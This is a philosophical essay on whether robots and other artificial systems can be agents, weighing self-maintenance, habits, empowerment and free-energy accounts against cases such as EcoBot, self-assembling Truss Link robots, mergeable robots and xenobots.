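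Floridi and Sanders hold that people understand systems only through models, and that even a good model, or frame of reference, doesn't reveal a system's intrinsic nature. But this applies to all knowledge, including knowledge of a robot's mass, so it gives no special reason to doubt that agency is intrinsic.

A defender of frame-dependence still has one strong argument. Even if closure picks out the cell, someone had to decide that closure mattered. An engineer who cared about finding a route across unfamiliar ground would rank a planetary rover above a bacterium, and nothing in the dynamics of either would prove her standard wrong. This is true, but every general term needs a standard. Whether a whale is a fish depends on what "fish" means, and once people have settled that, they can find the answer by examining the whale. Similarly, once people agree on a standard for agency, whether the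 lamp robot meets it can be a fact about the robot. The remaining disagreement is about how strict the standard should be.

### Strict and permissive concepts

In *A Hermeneutical Back-and-Forth Between Different Approaches to Agency*, Stankozi (2023) argues that researchers shouldn't settle on one standard too soon. She borrows Pamela Lyon's distinction between "anthropogenic" approaches, which start from human beings, and "biogenic" ones, which start from simple organisms. Researchers who start from people tend to expect conscious intentions, and so exclude almost everything else. Those who start from bacteria compare organisms with dead matter, and so find agency nearly everywhere in the living world.

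Stankozi recommends moving repeatedly between the two. She compares this to judging a child's abilities. Any child seems immature next to an adult and capable next to a baby, so a fair judge makes both comparisons. She suggests that researchers developing a theory stop now and then to ask how an opponent would describe the same thing, and then read what opponents have actually written.

Stankozi uses the swimming bacterium to show how this could work. Someone used to thinking about people might ask whether a bacterium that influences its own chemistry has anything like a point of view. Imagining what it is like to be a bacterium would be the wrong way to answer, so the researcher should return to the biology and look for a mechanism that could give the bacterium a point of view. The move also works in the other direction. She complains that biogenic researchers use words such as "regulating"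 and "sense" too loosely, without discussing when an organism is doing something and when something is merely happening to it. Cummins had made much the same complaint about "modulate".

Her proposal doesn't imply that agency is relative. She says that agency "need not depend on the observer's explanatory point of view", and that a researcher with a rigid perspective can miss things either way. She also treats agency as a matter of degree, with several dimensions, and a system can score higher on some than on others.

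Stankozi sets artificial systems aside, but her method is useful for them because robots don't fall neatly between bacteria and people. The lamp robot has neither reasons for what it does, as a person has, nor a body that it keeps rebuilding, as a bacterium has. A rover that plans its route an hour ahead would be more like a person in that respect but no more like a bacterium, so a researcher who made only one of these comparisons would misjudge how much the extra planning had changed.

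## Whether an artificial system must make or sustain itself to be an agent

One of the strictest standards requires an agent to build and maintain its own body. The lamp robot fails it, as does any machine that depends on a mechanic for new parts. The usual case for this standard begins with single cells. In *Agency in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Moreno and Etxeberria (2005) argued that in the simplest organisms, acting on the environment and constructing oneself are two aspects of one organization, separable only in thought.

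### Acting and self-construction in a cell

A cell's ion pumps keep it from taking in so much water that it bursts. Moreno, Etxeberria and Umerez (2008), in *The autonomy of biological individuals and artificial models*, use this example to distinguish constitutive processes, which produce the system, from interactive ones, which control its exchanges with its surroundings. But the two kinds depend on each other, because pumping keeps chemicals in the cell at the levels its reactions require, and those reactions produce the membrane. So a description of how the cell deals with its surroundings would have to include many of the same events as a description of how it stays alive.

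In *Adaptivity*, Barandiaran and Moreno (2008) conclude that a cell exists only while matter and energy flow through it, so it can't exist before it interacts with its environment. They criticise Maturana and Varela for treating the environment mainly as a source of disturbances that the organism has to compensate for, when it also supplies what the organism is made from.

On this view, self-construction explains why some of a cell's activities can go wrong. Barandiaran and Moreno distinguish norms from regulation, which means holding something steady against disturbances. An organism that very reliably held its temperature at 42°C could be regulating well but harming itself, because it would be failing by the standard of what keeps it alive. A thermostat set to 42°C has no standard beyond its setting, so if the setting is a mistake, it is a mistake for the people who live in the house.

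Barandiaran and Moreno don't count every adaptive response as agency. When *E. coli* runs out of glucose but has lactose available, it switches on genes for digesting lactose. They don't count this as agency because the changes are mostly internal. They do call the bacterium an agent when it swims towards sugar, because it changes its relation to its surroundings and then responds to the result.

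### How a nervous system separates them

In large animals, acting and self-construction come apart to some extent. A bacterium's signals are chemicals in the same fluid as its metabolism, so more elaborate signalling would start to interfere with the reactions that keep it alive. Distance is another obstacle. The time a molecule takes to diffuse grows roughly with the square of the distance. If a small molecule crosses a bacterium one micrometre long in a thousandth of a second, then crossing a millimetre, which is a thousand times as far, takes

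0.001 × 1,000² = 1,000 seconds

or about 17 minutes. An animal that had to wait that long for a message from its skin to reach its muscles would not catch much.

Neurons, which appeared about 600 million years ago, carry fast electrical signals along particular routes and barely disturb the metabolism around them. Barandiaran and Moreno call this "hierarchical decoupling", meaning that metabolism builds the nervous system and supplies its energy but leaves most of its activity undetermined. Other neurons and the animal's senses are a better guide to what a neuron will do than the state of the animal's liver. Muscles also use their own energy to move, so the effect of a nerve signal depends on its pattern rather than its power.

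The separation is only local, because hunger, pain and other bodily signals still steer behaviour towards what metabolism needs. Barandiaran and Moreno therefore distinguish two kinds of embodiment. Sensorimotor embodiment is the way an animal's shape, joints and senses affect how it moves and what it perceives. Biological embodiment is the set of needs that its behaviour has to satisfy. Roboticists have worked mostly on the sensorimotor side, and some walking machines have legs whose mechanics let them walk without any controller. Barandiaran and Moreno argue that most robots lack biological embodiment, and with it norms of their own.

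This account helps explain why robots look like agents. An animal's steering is partly independent of its metabolism, so an engineer can copy the steering and leave out the metabolism. The lamp robot is a crude copy of this kind.

However, the account also makes animals more like robots than its defenders might like. Barandiaran and Moreno say that from the standpoint of sensing and moving, the limits within which an animal must stay are "externally defined", because the rest of the body sets them. An animal's nervous system therefore receives its basic goals from elsewhere, much as a robot's controller does. They can answer that the nervous system is part of the organism that has those needs, and dies with it if they go unmet. The lamp robot's designer, by contrast, does not die if the robot fails.

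### Designing something that designs itself

Moreno and colleagues argue that a strictly designed machine can hardly be autonomous. Either its actions leave its identity unchanged, so it doesn't make itself what it is, or they change its identity, so the machine is no longer the direct result of its design.

The dilemma succeeds against a machine whose designer has settled everything. But its second possibility is a machine that somebody started and that then remade itself, and the argument doesn't show that such a machine can't be autonomous. Moreno and colleagues accept this, and say that if people did produce a truly autonomous system, its being autonomous, or even alive, would matter more than its being artificial. Engineers would have to work indirectly, setting up simple conditions from which a more complicated organization could develop.

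They also thought researchers had divided the task unhelpfully. Roboticists studied how machines interact with their surroundings and neglected how a system might produce itself, while people who modelled self-producing chemical networks tended to neglect interaction. Joining a good robot to a good chemical model wouldn't be enough by itself, because on the strict view the robot's movements and the chemistry must keep each other going.

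### Whether agency needs an evolutionary history

In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, the biologists Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) think it unlikely that machines could develop even minimal agency of their own. They attribute agency only to cells and organisms made of cells. They exclude viruses because a virus needs a host cell to do anything, and they exclude ecosystems even though ecosystems contain agents.

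Soto and Sonnenschein's main reasons concern an organism's history, material and needs. A flame can start wherever there is fuel and heat, but every organism comes from an earlier organism, so it carries the results of a long evolution. A carpenter can make a hammer from various materials, but an organism's functions are inseparable from the particular molecules it is made of. An organism also has to find food and avoid becoming food. They argue that an artificial agent could not maintain itself, reproduce or generate its own hardware, and they ask who would judge whether its actions had succeeded.

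If an agent must descend from an earlier organism, the first organisms weren't agents. If we accept this and say that agency developed gradually, then at some point there were agents whose ancestors weren't agents, and their organization made the difference, not merely their having ancestors. The swampman raises the same problem for the requirement of descent, because he has no ancestors at all. History may well explain how such an intricate organization came about, but that doesn't mean an engineer who produced one by a different route would have failed to make an agent.

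The argument from material is stronger for some parts of the body than for others. A mechanical heart valve does a valve's job, and the patient who has one is still an agent. But the valve doesn't repair itself, and steel parts could hardly replace every enzyme in a cell. So material matters much more if an agent has to rebuild its own parts. The argument therefore supports the strict view only if we already assume that an agent must construct itself.

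Their point about food is better because it is about something that ordinary machines now lack, though engineers might change that.

### From the agents we know to the agents that could exist

The philosopher Meincke (2018), in *Bio-agency and the possibility of artificial agents*, challenged the claim that agency essentially requires metabolism. She agreed that critics of robotics had found important differences between organisms and existing robots, but objected that they drew conclusions about "agency-as-it-could-be" from "agency-as-we-know-it" without good empirical or conceptual grounds.

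1. Every uncontroversial agent has a metabolism.
2. In these agents, metabolism produces an individual with needs, and the needs give it norms.
3. Robots have no metabolism.
4. So robots are not agents.

The conclusion doesn't follow unless *only* metabolism can produce an individual with needs. There are three ways to defend this missing premise.

All known life appears to descend from a common ancestor, so the billions of organisms that make and sustain themselves aren't independent cases. Their number is therefore weak evidence that every agent must do so, even without a clear counterexample.

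A defender could instead say that metabolism is part of what "agent" means. That would settle the matter only by definition, and the 2009 definition doesn't support it, since it doesn't require agents to be alive.

The best defence is the physical point, made by Barandiaran and Moreno, that molecules can form parts with different shapes and functions, such as membranes and catalysts, while the system they belong to keeps producing them. Most purely physical forms of self-organization, such as lasers and the regular patterns of flow in a heated liquid, can't do this. This is a good reason to expect chemistry wherever agents arise without help, but a weaker reason to require it in machines, because a robot already has parts with different shapes and functions. The robot lacks a way to make them, and nobody has shown that only chemistry could provide one.

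Meincke's objection therefore refutes the claim that a robot could never be an agent, but it doesn't show that any robot is one. To be an agent, a robot without a metabolism would need something that plays the same role, and the lamp robot has no such thing.

In *On Minimal Autonomous Agency* (2018), Moreno distinguished between asking what the simplest known agent is and asking what the simplest possible agent would be. He considered the second question more radical because it concerns the simplest materials and organization from which someone could obtain an agent. He argued that researchers ultimately need to study how living things produced agents to answer it, although building one in the laboratory might seem the better approach. Meincke could agree with this as advice about where to look, since an engineer can learn from cells what an agent has to achieve without assuming that cells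 are the only way to achieve it.

### Autonomy without life

Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, looks for agents that aren't alive by considering people together with their tools. When someone works through a problem with a computer, each one's next step depends on what the other has just done. Tomczyk argues that the pair, though not an organism, can count as one system that meets the three conditions from 2009. It acts on its surroundings for the sake of something that one part of it values.

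Tomczyk makes a similar case for groups. One example is a queue, which the sociologist Dave Elder-Vass used to show how a group can influence its members. Nobody outside the queue has to enforce its rule, because anyone who wants to be served has to wait like everybody else. She doubts that a queue has a goal, but thinks that groups formed for a purpose can create and enforce norms of their own.

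The management scholar John Mingers objected that groups don't produce their members, who are born elsewhere and can leave. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann's theory avoids this objection because in it a social system consists of communications rather than people, and each communication gives rise to further ones. Mingers replied that Luhmann hadn't explained how communications arise without people to make them.

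Tomczyk admits that in all these cases the living members meet the crucial conditions. As with the lamp robot and its engineer, the examples therefore show at most that an agent can have some nonliving parts, not that it could do without living parts altogether. Tomczyk leaves wholly artificial systems for separate treatment but doesn't rule them out, and suggests that an artificial agent would function like an organism without being biologically alive.

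### Light-seeking robots with their sensors swapped

Other researchers have looked for self-maintenance in behaviour, which would not require living parts. A habit can sustain itself, since people often repeat an action because they have done it before, and repeating it strengthens the habit. Barandiaran and colleagues allowed for norms of this kind when they said that an agent may need to maintain its habits as well as its body. If a robot's patterns of sensing and moving depended on one another and would fade without repetition, they might form a closed network, which would give the robot sensorimotor autonomy.

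Ezequiel Di Paolo, who co-wrote the 2009 definition, took an early step in this direction with the simulated robots he described in *Organismically inspired robotics* (2003). Each robot had two light sensors, two motors and a small neural network. The network's connections changed only when the activity of its artificial neurons went outside a certain range. Di Paolo used artificial evolution, in which a computer repeatedly copies the best performers with small random changes. He selected robots for approaching lights and for keeping their neurons' activity within the range.

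He then swapped the left and right sensors. The robots had not experienced this swap while evolving, and at first they moved away from the light. But the disruption pushed neurons out of their range, so the connections began to change, and in successful cases the robots eventually approached lights again.

A much cruder version of the lamp robot shows why this can work. Let *L* and *R* be what the robot's controller receives as its left and right readings, and let

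turn to the left = *g* × (*L* − *R*)

With *g* = 1, the robot turns towards the lamp. After the swap, the controller receives the readings the wrong way round, so the robot turns away. Suppose that whenever ten minutes pass in dim light, the robot picks a new *g* at random between −1 and 1. Half of these values are negative, and with the sensors swapped, a negative *g* turns the robot back towards the lamp. If ten minutes is long enough for it to return, the chance that it is still going wrong after five picks is

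0.5^5 = 0.031

or about 3 per cent. Once it reaches the lamp, the light is no longer dim and *g* stops changing. Nobody has to tell the robot that its sensors have been swapped. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had described this principle in the 1950s, and Di Paolo's robots used a gradual version of it with many connections.

The ordinary lamp robot would have driven into the corner and stayed there. Di Paolo's robots responded to failure in a way that depended on their internal state, which answers part of the complaint that failure leaves a robot unchanged. But the range for their neurons still came from outside the robots. In the crude version, an engineer who replaced "dim" with "bright" would get a robot that learned to avoid the lamp. In Di Paolo's version, approaching the light went with keeping the neurons in range because he had selected for both. When a neuron left its range, the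 connections changed but the neuron didn't decay or die, so the robot didn't need to keep its neurons in range to persist.

Di Paolo proposed that the next robots should conserve a way of behaving, not just the activity of some neurons.

### A habit that needs repeating

Matthew Egbert and Xabier Barandiaran built a model of this in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior* (2014). Their simulated robot's controller records what the robot senses and does. When the robot is later in a similar state, the records made in similar states push it to continue as it did before. Each record gradually loses influence, but regains it whenever the robot returns to a similar state. Repeating a behaviour therefore strengthens the records that produce it.

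Some round numbers, chosen here only for illustration, show how such a habit can survive or fade. Suppose a record loses 1 unit of weight every second and gains 10 units for each second that the robot spends near the recorded state. The lamp robot has a habit of driving in a circuit that takes 40 seconds and keeps it near that state for 5 of them. In each lap, the record's weight changes by

(10 × 5) − (1 × 40) = +10

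If someone puts a chair in the way, so that a lap takes 60 seconds, the change becomes

(10 × 5) − (1 × 60) = −10

A record that starts with a weight of 100 would then disappear after ten laps, or ten minutes.

Egbert and Barandiaran found that, under certain conditions, self-maintaining patterns formed across the controller, the robot's body and its environment. Different environments gave rise to different habits. The robot received no reward for taking a particular route, which is the important difference from reinforcement learning. The patterns weren't located in the controller alone, because the records would fade if the robot's movements stopped bringing it back to them.

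Persistence isn't enough for agency, however, since a candle flame also sustains itself. A habit has to respond to threats as well.

Later work on the same kind of model tested the habits against the 2009 definition. It argued that some structures in the simulation qualify as autonomous individuals and can adapt to changes in the environment in ways that help them persist. It then compared this adaptation with two ways bacteria might find food. In metabolism-independent swimming, a bacterium responds to a chemical outside it, whatever the state of its metabolism. In metabolism-based swimming, how well its metabolism is working affects how it swims.

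The comparison is useful because a system's behavior can benefit it without depending on whether it has benefited. The lamp robot steers the same way whether its battery is full or nearly empty, so its steering resembles the metabolism-independent kind. A habit would resemble the metabolism-based kind if its weakening changed the robot's behavior in a way that tended to restore the habit.

A habit can also shut down the machine that has it. If the lamp robot's usual circuit never crosses the charging dock, the battery runs down and the habit ends. Circuits that include the dock last longer, so after a few weeks an observer might find only robots whose habits keep them charged. That would happen because the other habits had ended, and wouldn't show that any robot had changed its route because its battery was low.

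### Whether a simulated habit can really fade

A critic could object that nothing in these models is at risk. A computer can simulate a storm without getting wet, and perhaps it can simulate a precarious habit without creating one. The record's weight falls because a line of the program subtracts 1 from it. If a programmer deletes that line, the habit lasts as long as the computer does. She can also save the simulation and restart it later from the same point.

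The objection is strongest when the robot's body and the room are also simulated, because even the driving is then only a series of numbers that stand for positions. It is weaker when the same controller runs a physical robot, which really drives round the room and stops doing so if the weights fall too low. The habit is then an actual pattern of movement that depends on being repeated, although its fragility still comes from a rule that someone wrote.

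The robot's habit needs repetition only because its program makes unused habits fade. It isn't obvious that this matters, since brains also actively weaken connections they don't use, and nobody says that a forgotten piano piece was never a precarious habit just because a molecular mechanism removed it. But a brain without that mechanism would still need to maintain its connections continually, because the proteins in them break down. The robot's computer also uses energy, but the same energy preserves every stored number, whether or not the robot repeats its habit.

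By the 2009 definition, the robot's habit is still precarious, because it runs down when the rest of the network stops supporting it. But the comparison shows that precariousness can be an optional feature of a machine. A critic who wants to exclude such machines must add to the 2009 definition a requirement that nobody can switch the precariousness off.

The other worry is that the designer still sets the criterion, only a more general one, because she tells the robot to repeat itself instead of telling it to reach the lamp. She does choose that rule, and she could have written one that weakened repeated behaviour instead. But the rule doesn't determine which habits form. If two robots start with the same program and have different experiences, one might come to circle the lamp and the other to patrol the wall, and moving a chair could then threaten one habit without affecting the other.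 The designer would have to examine the robots to find out what each one was maintaining, whereas she would already know a score she had written herself.

Dennett's comparison between design and evolution applies here too, since evolution gave animals their general capacity to form habits. Someone who argues that only organisms are agents must therefore rely on the robot's lack of a self-maintaining body, not on who wrote the rule.

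Barandiaran still sets strict conditions for agency, but being alive isn't one of them. In *Transforming Agency* (2024), he and Lola Almendros argued that large language models are not autonomous agents. A language model isn't the product of its own activity, they wrote, and isn't even directly affected by it. It doesn't generate its own norms, and it only partly counts as the source of its interactions. By these criteria, the habit-forming robot has a stronger claim to agency than a language model, because its actions change the pattern that guides its later behavior.

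### Replacing the score with a general quantity

Froese and Ziemke, who had asked whether features of the world could matter to a robot itself, turned the theory into design principles. The two central ones are that an artificial agent must generate its own identity at some level of description and must actively regulate its interactions in relation to the conditions under which it can continue. Because the first principle says "at some level of description", a network of habits could qualify. Under these principles, better sensors and motors wouldn't be enough, since a robot could have excellent ones and still have nothing to preserve.

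Christian Guckelsberger and Christoph Salge proposed a way to meet these principles in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?* (2016). Empowerment measures how much a system's actions can affect what it will sense later. More exactly, it is the largest amount of information, in bits, that the choice of action could carry about the later sensor readings:

empowerment = max *I*(action; later sensor reading)

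When the result of every action is certain, this equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of different readings the system can bring about. Suppose a charged lamp robot can make four moves, each with a different result. In a narrow corner, the same four moves have only two different results between them. With a flat battery, the robot stays where it is whatever it tries.

open floor: log₂ 4 = 2 bits
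corner: log₂ 2 = 1 bit
flat battery: log₂ 1 = 0 bits

A robot that tried to keep its empowerment high would therefore have a reason to avoid corners and keep its battery charged, even if nobody had given it either goal. Guckelsberger and Salge argued that empowerment is a truly intrinsic standard of value because it depends only on the robot's body and its relation to its surroundings.

But a robot that maximises its empowerment may choose more options over survival. If the robot is beside a panel that lets it switch on any one of 16 differently coloured lights, its empowerment is log₂ 16, or 4 bits, twice as much as on the open floor. If it considers only its next action, it will stay at the panel until its battery runs out. If it plans far enough ahead and has an accurate model of its battery, it will leave in time to recharge. An engineer has to choose how far ahead it plans and what its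 model includes.

Empowerment also doesn't indicate who made the robot or who maintains it, so at most it helps with the principle about regulation. Guckelsberger and Salge seem to recognise this, since they say empowerment must rest on a precarious existence to give an agent a meaningful world. A robot could maximise empowerment without such an existence.

*The Problem of Meaning* (2022) considers a different quantity. It starts from the difficulty of building artificial agents that respond to what is relevant in a given context, as organisms do. The suggested solution is to give artificial agents sensorimotor autonomy, and to model it with Friston's free-energy principle. Roughly, this principle treats a system that persists as one that keeps its sensory states close to those its model predicts. Free energy is an upper limit on surprise, which in bits is

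surprise = −log₂ *P*(sensor reading)

Suppose the lamp robot's model gives bright readings a probability of 0.9 and dark ones a probability of 0.1. A bright reading then has a surprise of 0.15 bits and a dark one 3.32 bits, so a robot that acts to reduce surprise will drive to the lamp. If an engineer swaps the two probabilities, the same rule will drive it into the dark. The rule gives the robot a goal only through the probabilities in its model, which the engineer supplied.

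*The Problem of Meaning* can answer this, because it proposes that self-sustaining patterns of sensing and moving supply the norms, rather than free energy alone. The mathematics then describes how those patterns persist and adapt. If the lamp robot expected light because its own habits had led it to light, its expectations would have a source other than the engineer. The proposal would then depend on the answers to the same questions about habits as Egbert and Barandiaran's model does.

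Critics had already argued that the free-energy principle doesn't fit the enactive account. Some said that it leaves out how an organism's history changes the way it learns, and others that a system that minimises free energy would fail the condition of interactional asymmetry. *The Problem of Meaning* replies that it is too early to call the two approaches incompatible, and that the principle offers a formal way to think about engineering autonomy. But a formal model of autonomy doesn't make a machine autonomous. An engineer with equations for a self-sustaining habit would still have to build a robot whose habit would disappear if the robot stopped acting on it.

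## Machines that merge, feed themselves or are built from living cells

The lamp robot has a fixed body, runs on mains electricity and can't replace its own wheels. Engineers have built machines that differ from it in one or more of these ways, and each challenges a different part of the argument about agency.

### Ten robots under one controller

If someone bolted two lamp robots together, they would form a single object, but their two controllers might steer it in different directions. Mathews, Christensen and colleagues (2017), in *Mergeable nervous systems for robots*, solved this problem for small wheeled robots that join up by themselves. Each robot is 17 centimetres across and has a camera, coloured lights and a gripper. When one robot grips another, its controller gives up authority to the gripped robot's controller. The joined robots form a tree with a single "brain unit" at the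 root. The other units analyse their own camera images, pass a short summary up the tree and receive general commands, such as to back away from an object. Each unit then converts the command into movements of its own wheels.

In the main demonstration, ten units joined into larger and larger bodies while a green object moved around them. Whatever its shape, each body lit the three lights nearest the object and backed away if it came too close. A message takes 100 milliseconds to pass between neighbouring units and has to travel to the brain unit and back. If the furthest unit is *n* steps from the brain unit, the slowest reaction therefore takes

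2 × *n* × 100 milliseconds

or one second for the ten-unit body, where *n* was 5.

Mathews and colleagues also made the brain unit of an eight-unit body fail. A brain unit normally sends a regular "heartbeat" signal. When the signal stopped, the three units attached to the faulty one let go of it, became the brain units of three smaller bodies, and then rejoined. When an ordinary unit failed, the body dropped the section containing it and attached two spares. People had built the spares, caused the faults and written the rules of behaviour by hand, including the steps for reassembling that particular shape.

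The designers' protocol and the robots' operation both help to move the boundary of a body. The protocol determines which controller gives up control, and the designers could have chosen the opposite rule. But the robots' movements determine which units end up in which body, and from then on, which wheels a brain unit controls is a matter of cause and effect. An experimenter could find the edge of a body by sending its brain unit a false signal and seeing which wheels turned. Tugging at the grippers might give a different answer, because joined units communicate by Wi-Fi. When a brain unit fails, its neighbours briefly remain attached to a unit that no longer controls them.

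Shared control is therefore a reason to treat a robot as one thing, and this reason doesn't depend on its parts being bolted together or on an observer's interests. Barandiaran and colleagues mentioned only mechanical cohesion and performance criteria, so their description of why people call robots agents is incomplete. The merged robot still fails their stricter condition, because its units don't keep one another in existence. If it splits into ten, each unit continues to work as a separate robot, whereas a cell cut into ten pieces would die. Having a boundary that follows a rule somebody wrote doesn't exclude the robot, since the cells of an embryo also follow inherited rules about which neighbours to stick to.

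Merging also changes what counts as the source of an action. A single unit that backs away from the object is responding to its own camera. Once it joins a larger body, it may turn its wheels in response to something only a unit at the far end has detected. The whole body is a better candidate for the source of that retreat, as the mother was when she moved her kitten, although here the unit's own motors move it. Merging doesn't give the robots goals of their own, since Mathews and colleagues wanted them to retreat and a robot that stayed where it was would have lost nothing.

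### Robots that run on flies and sewage

Like the lamp robot, EcoBot-II drives towards a light. In *Artificial symbiosis*, Ieropoulos, Melhuish and colleagues describe how it gets its electricity from eight microbial fuel cells, which they filled with bacteria from sewage sludge. As the bacteria break down food, some of the electrons they release flow through a wire to an electrode that is open to the air. The robot stores the electrical energy until it reaches a set level, then uses it for a short movement.

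With one dead fly in each fuel cell, EcoBot-II moved 2 or 3 centimetres about every 14 minutes, and took about six hours to travel 50 centimetres. In longer runs it kept going for 11 days on average and covered about two metres. It also measured the temperature and sent the readings by radio. People put in the flies and moistened the electrodes by hand. Reaching the light brought the robot no food, so its activities formed a line:

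flies → bacteria → electricity → motion → light

The lamp robot, which recharges where it arrives, comes closer to looking after itself.

Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues (2010), in *EcoBot-III*, described a successor with an artificial digestive system. According to The Engineer's *The rise of the energy autonomous robot*, it had 48 fuel cells and moved along a steel track between a supply of wastewater and a supply of tap water. Pumps carried the food from its stomach to the bacteria, and another pump pushed undigested waste into a tray once a day. The line had become a ring:

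bacteria → electricity → driving and pumping → food → bacteria

Ieropoulos told The Engineer that the microbes and the machine depended on each other, and called this "the closing of the cycle". The cycle lasted seven days, until a pump broke and people had to intervene.

A review, *Microbial fuel cells*, calls EcoBot-III the first self-sustainable robot. That is reasonable if it means that the robot could collect and digest its own food, although people had built and stocked the heated enclosure where it did so. The robot's bacteria power the pump that brings them food, but they couldn't mend it when it broke. They can grow, divide and repair themselves, and they could also live without the robot, since they came from sewage. So EcoBot-III combines bacteria that maintain themselves with a machine that they run but don't maintain.

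*Research Trends and Future Perspectives in Marine Biomimicking Robotics* similarly denies that such fuel cells are equivalent to a metabolism, because they aren't spread throughout the robot's structure. An animal's stomach isn't spread throughout its body either, but the body uses the digested food to rebuild cells everywhere else, while EcoBot-III's food only supplies the rest of the machine with current.

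The robot is arguably the source of its own feeding, since its motors and pumps start the flow of food, though the track had already fixed its route. It is less clear whose goal the feeding serves. Ieropoulos said in Scientific American that the robot "performs the task we design it to do". But the task was to stay fed, so the designers wanted what the robot needed to keep running. If they had lost interest, the score would have stopped mattering, but the robot would still have stopped without food. The bacteria's need for food is clearly their own. A critic can say that the machine merely houses them, and a defender can reply that people also depend on the bacteria in their guts.

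Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, holds that current machines pursue only goals people assign them, but that machines able to seek energy and reproduce would have agency of a biological kind. Hossaini uses forms of the word "autocatalytic" both for machines that fuel themselves and for machines that build their own replacements. The two abilities need separate names and tests, because a robot can have one without the other: EcoBot-III fuelled itself for a week but made none of its own parts.

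### Growing by picking up parts

An organism's food also supplies the material for its body. In *Robot Metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024) tried to give robots something similar. Their basic part, the Truss Link, is a bar that stretches from 28 to 43 centimetres and has a magnet at each end. A single link can only crawl backwards and forwards, but several can join to make a larger robot.

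Wyder and colleagues set two conditions for calling such growth metabolism. The robot must grow without active physical help from anything except robots made of the same parts, and it may take in energy and material only in the form of robots or robot parts. A link comes with charged batteries, so a robot that absorbs one gains both energy and material.

The main experiment began with six separate links on a sloping, carpeted course. Three joined into a triangle and the other three into a star. The triangle then joined the star to make a flat shape, which crawled off a ledge and folded itself into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which increased its speed down a 10-degree slope by more than 66.5 per cent. In another experiment, a robot let go of a "dead" walking stick, which rolled away down the slope,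 and replaced it with a link it had found.

A person at a keyboard controlled the links in every physical experiment, sometimes by starting a pre-programmed sequence of movements. Folding the tetrahedron was especially hard. Over 37 attempts, the researchers moved an obstacle and flattened the carpet while the operator learned the controls. They later found that one robot could help others fold by lifting them through a slot. After 61 trials of different arrangements, this method produced three tetrahedra in ten attempts.

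To see whether links could grow without an operator, Wyder and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of 20 minutes in which the links moved at random. The flat shape appeared in 44.3 per cent of runs, helped by starting positions that favoured it, but the tetrahedron never appeared. They nevertheless concluded that more runs would have produced one, and that links could therefore "grow" even if they acted randomly. The simulation can't establish this. If the chance of a tetrahedron were 0.15 per cent per run, the probability of seeing none in 2,000 runs would be

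0.9985^2,000 ≈ 0.05

So the chance is unlikely to be much above 0.15 per cent, but the results are compatible with any lower figure, including zero. The physical tetrahedron shows that the folding is possible, though only with a skilled operator choosing the movements.

People therefore contributed in two ways, which bear on different questions. First, they made the links, at a cost of more than $200 each in materials. Animals also depend on other organisms to make their food, so this matters less than it may seem. Humans, for example, can't make some amino acids and have to eat them. But an amino acid does very little until a cell builds it into a protein, while a Truss Link comes with its own motors, batteries and computer, so the robot gains a working part without having to make one.

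Even so, replacing parts is an advance on the lamp robot. If any link in a robot could be replaced by the others, the robot's structure could outlast all its original parts, and the robot would come much closer to maintaining itself. Wyder and colleagues demonstrated replacement only for the walking stick, which the tetrahedron doesn't need.

The operator is a bigger problem. The conditions for robot metabolism rule out physical help but allow someone to control the robot from a keyboard, so a robot can satisfy them while a person makes its decisions. The links supplied the force, but the operator decided when the robot should reach for a part and which part it should take. The operator was therefore the source of the growth in the sense that matters for agency, and the aim of growing came from the researchers. The researchers did program each link to let go without a command when its battery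 runs low, but this is a safety rule much like a fuse.

### Frog cells in a shape chosen by a computer

Xenobots reverse the situation, because their parts maintain themselves and people choose the shape. Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues built them from the cells of *Xenopus laevis*, the African clawed frog, as described in *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms* (2020). They gave a computer a goal, such as travelling as far as possible in ten seconds, and two kinds of building block, one that contracted and one that didn't. The computer generated random designs, simulated them, and replaced the worst with altered copies of the best. It ran this search 100 times from different starting points.

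The researchers then built the most promising design by hand. They took skin and heart tissue from frog embryos, let the pieces heal together and carved the result with forceps and a hot wire. The heart muscle contracted and pushed the body along the bottom of a dish. In 27 ten-minute trials, six of these organisms tended to move in the direction the simulation had predicted. They travelled significantly less far when the researchers turned them upside down, which suggests that the design caused the movement.

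The case for treating a xenobot as a single thing is much stronger than the case for a robot. A xenobot's cells keep themselves alive for days or weeks without added food, and its tissue closes cuts. Clumps of these cells also tend to fill in small gaps, so the researchers had to reject designs with notches narrower than about a tenth of a millimetre. The living processes inside a xenobot depend on one another, even though the researchers imposed its overall shape.

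The goal of moving across the dish, however, came from the researchers. The movement did nothing to keep the xenobot alive, since it wasn't looking for food and didn't need to. By the 2009 definition, the movement was no more an action than the Parkinson's tremor was. Closing a cut does help maintain the xenobot, but it is mostly internal repair, which Barandiaran and Moreno wouldn't count as agency. So a xenobot can have its own boundary and be the source of its movement, but still have no goal in moving.

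In *Artificial Life and 'Nature's Purposes'*, Popa (2020) goes further and suggests that the autonomy people see in such creatures may be a "mere projection of human agency". The argument relies on the theory of selected effects, a version of the history account of norms. On this theory, a harmless butterfly's markings are for deterring predators because earlier butterflies with those markings survived.

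1. If the behavioural autonomy of artificial life differs from that of organisms only in degree, similar explanations should be available for both.
2. Evolutionary history explains what an organism's behaviour is for, but artificial life has no such history.
3. So the difference is not only one of degree.

One objection is that the xenobots' designs came from a process of selection. Popa replies that the computer kept a design because it met the programmer's criterion, so the selection was part of the programmer's work. But the same could be said of breeding. The philosopher Elselijn Kingma argued that a dairy cow's high milk yield has a biological function, since it made cows more likely to survive and reproduce with human help. Popa answers that breeders had intentions, and that they changed or took over a function natural selection had already produced.

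Even if Popa is right about milk, a cow still acts when she walks to a stream to drink. The origin of one trait doesn't determine whether the animal is an agent, or whether the rest of her behavior serves someone else's purpose. Popa's argument is therefore strongest against the claim that a xenobot has a goal of crossing the dish. It doesn't show that the xenobot's self-repair is an observer's projection, and Popa explicitly sets aside whether such a system makes and maintains itself.

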